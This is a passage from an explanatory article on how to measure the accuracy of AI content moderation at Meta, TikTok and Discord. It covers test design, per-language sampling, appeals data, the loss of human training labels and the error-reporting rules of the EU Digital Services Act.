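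A detector with a lower error rate can also make more errors in total if it makes more decisions. If a model makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes twice as many decisions, mistakes rise by 74%. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Meta employees told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that each failure affects more users because AI works so much faster than a person. When a model misclassifies a phrase, the mistake affects posts across the whole platform rather than only those in one moderator's queue.

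### What would test the claim

Infobae notes that the accounts of Meta's tests don't explain how the company ran them, what counted as an error or which languages they covered, and that no independent party has checked the results. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes some of the method. The company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and switches to AI-first enforcement only when the model consistently outperforms existing systems in every test.

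It is still unclear where the test's correct answers came from. The models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. If the test also used such decisions as its answers, a model could score well by reproducing the reviewers' habits, including their prejudices. In a fairer test, a separate panel of experts would judge new posts without knowing what the model or the ordinary moderators had decided. Meta would also need to name the model it tested. It had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and a result for one doesn't carry over to the other.

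The test should report each language separately. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but a system can process a language without judging posts in it well. Employees told *The Guardian* that errors were worst outside English. Even a single language may be too broad. According to the Italian news site Key4biz, Meta has tools that send posts to moderators who understand particular Arabic dialects, so the company evidently accepts that dialect matters to the verdict. To measure a precision of about 90% to within three percentage points, experts need to label around 385 removals per language. For 80 languages, that is about 31,000 labels, which Meta can afford. Measuring recall would take many more.

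In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues ask Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones and to audit its models regularly on their actual performance. They are the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions.

Appeals data could help if they showed how many removals the models made, how many users appealed, how many won, and whether a person or another model decided each appeal. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who appeal often find only more AI. Both could be true if most appeals end before the final stage.

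Outside bodies have trouble checking whether bans were right because they often can't see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, looked at 4,600 cases of users who said Facebook, Instagram or Threads had wrongly banned them. Meta provided evidence in fewer than 100, according to MyJoyOnline. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) finds that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content that an independent review would need. A user's victory in such a case may therefore be weak evidence that the ban was wrong.

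### A count of takedowns

Campaigners have tried to fill the gap with their own records. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Reports often present this as a threefold rise in half the time.

The two numbers don't cover the same thing. Infobae reports that 514 of the 657 were on Meta and the rest were on other platforms. The scope may have changed in other ways too. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which gives a figure of 81 for 2024, says the 210 were removals and severe restrictions affecting groups that work on gender, health and justice.

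Even a perfectly consistent count would not give an error rate, because that requires knowing how many accounts Meta acted on and judging a random sample of them. Repro Uncensored can only record cases it hears about, and it probably hears about more as it becomes better known. The count also can't show that the language models made Meta's decisions worse, since some of the removals may have been correct, and people or older software may have made some of the wrong ones. It is still useful as a list of cases to investigate, and a sudden rise in one country is a good reason to audit removals there.

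### Where new human labels will come from

If language models replace most human review, platforms will also lose most of the human verdicts used to train those models. Suppose a platform used to send a million cases a month to moderators and a model now decides 900,000 of them. Moderators still produce 100,000 verdicts, but mainly on hard cases and appeals, which are a poor guide to the ordinary posts that the model decides alone. heise online reports that Meta has already trained its models partly on human decisions in appeals. If the platform fills the gap with the model's own decisions, training can reinforce the model's mistakes.

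A better source is a random sample of the cases the model has already decided, which moderators judge without seeing the model's answer. Sampling 1% of 900,000 cases a month would give 9,000 fresh verdicts. A language with 0.5% of the cases would get only 45 of these, so the platform would need to sample small languages more heavily and weight the results. It would also have to keep the test verdicts out of the training data.

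All this requires qualified people. Meta says its experts will continue to train and evaluate the models and that it plans to strengthen its specialized team, but employees describe "skeleton teams", with some groups down to a half or a third of their former size. If a platform cuts its reviewers for a language and rehires later, it won't have human verdicts from the months in between.

LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation's mental health'* reports that TikTok has also cut 400 moderators in London and 300 trust and safety jobs in Ireland, and plans to lay off all 250 moderators in Nashville. Lynda Ouazar, one of the London moderators, helped with the kind of comparison an operator needs, in which people and AI judged the same videos and her team reviewed the differences every week. Ouazar, who is suing TikTok, says the AI improved slowly and the team always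 concluded it wasn't ready. Ali Law, TikTok's director of public policy for Northern Europe, says newer models can tell a knife in a cooking video from a knife in a violent one. TikTok could support his view by publishing the weekly results.

Instead, TikTok points out that 85% of the content it removes for breaking its rules comes down without human input. This figure measures automation, and it would rise if TikTok dismissed moderators and changed nothing else. It doesn't measure how many of the removed videos broke no rules or how many violations stayed up.

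### When the human check fails

Some failures have nothing to do with how well a detector classifies or learns. Origo reports that Discord, a chat service, wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over about two months from May 2026. Its system compares uploaded images with databases of known harmful material, and it had matched harmless pictures such as spreadsheets, chessboards and game textures.

Discord knew that the matching sometimes produced false alarms, so a moderator was supposed to check each match. Because of a bug, the system banned the accounts immediately. Retraining a detector would not have fixed this, and testing the matching software alone would have shown only the false alarms that Discord already expected. To catch such a fault, an operator has to test the whole process, for example by counting bans with no recorded moderator's verdict. That count should be zero, so even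 a handful of such bans would have alerted Discord to the problem in May.

In August, a TikTok livestream of a man harming himself stayed up for about 15 minutes. TikTok said its AI flagged the stream within minutes, but the moderator who tried to take it down got an error message. The stream would still count as a successful detection when measuring the detector's recall.

### What EU law requires

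Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report at least every six months and, under Article 42, break the indicators down by official EU language, which would reveal some of the failures that a global average hides.

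The Act doesn't define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues warn that platforms could choose whichever measure makes them look best. The detector in the opening example correctly classified 8,000 violations and 995,000 innocent posts out of 1,010,000, so its literal accuracy was 99.3%, barely above the 98.7% for a detector that never flags anything. Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall. They connect each measure to a right the Act is meant to balance, since low precision interferes with free expression and low recall leaves discriminatory content in place. A single combined score such as F1 wouldn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

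They also suggest a shortcut for estimating recall: dividing the number of violations removed by the product of prevalence and the total number of posts. This works only if prevalence is the share of posts that break the rules. Meta measures prevalence as a share of views, so a violation seen by a million people counts a million times as much as one seen by a single person. Using Meta's published figure in the formula could make the recall estimate much too high or much too low.

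Article 20 requires platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which can't be made by automated means alone. A platform therefore can't hand the whole process to a language model, though a person may not study every complaint. The process also gives the operator supervised verdicts at a time when other human labels are becoming scarce. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too, so some of these verdicts will concern posts that the detector left up, but only posts that somebody reported.
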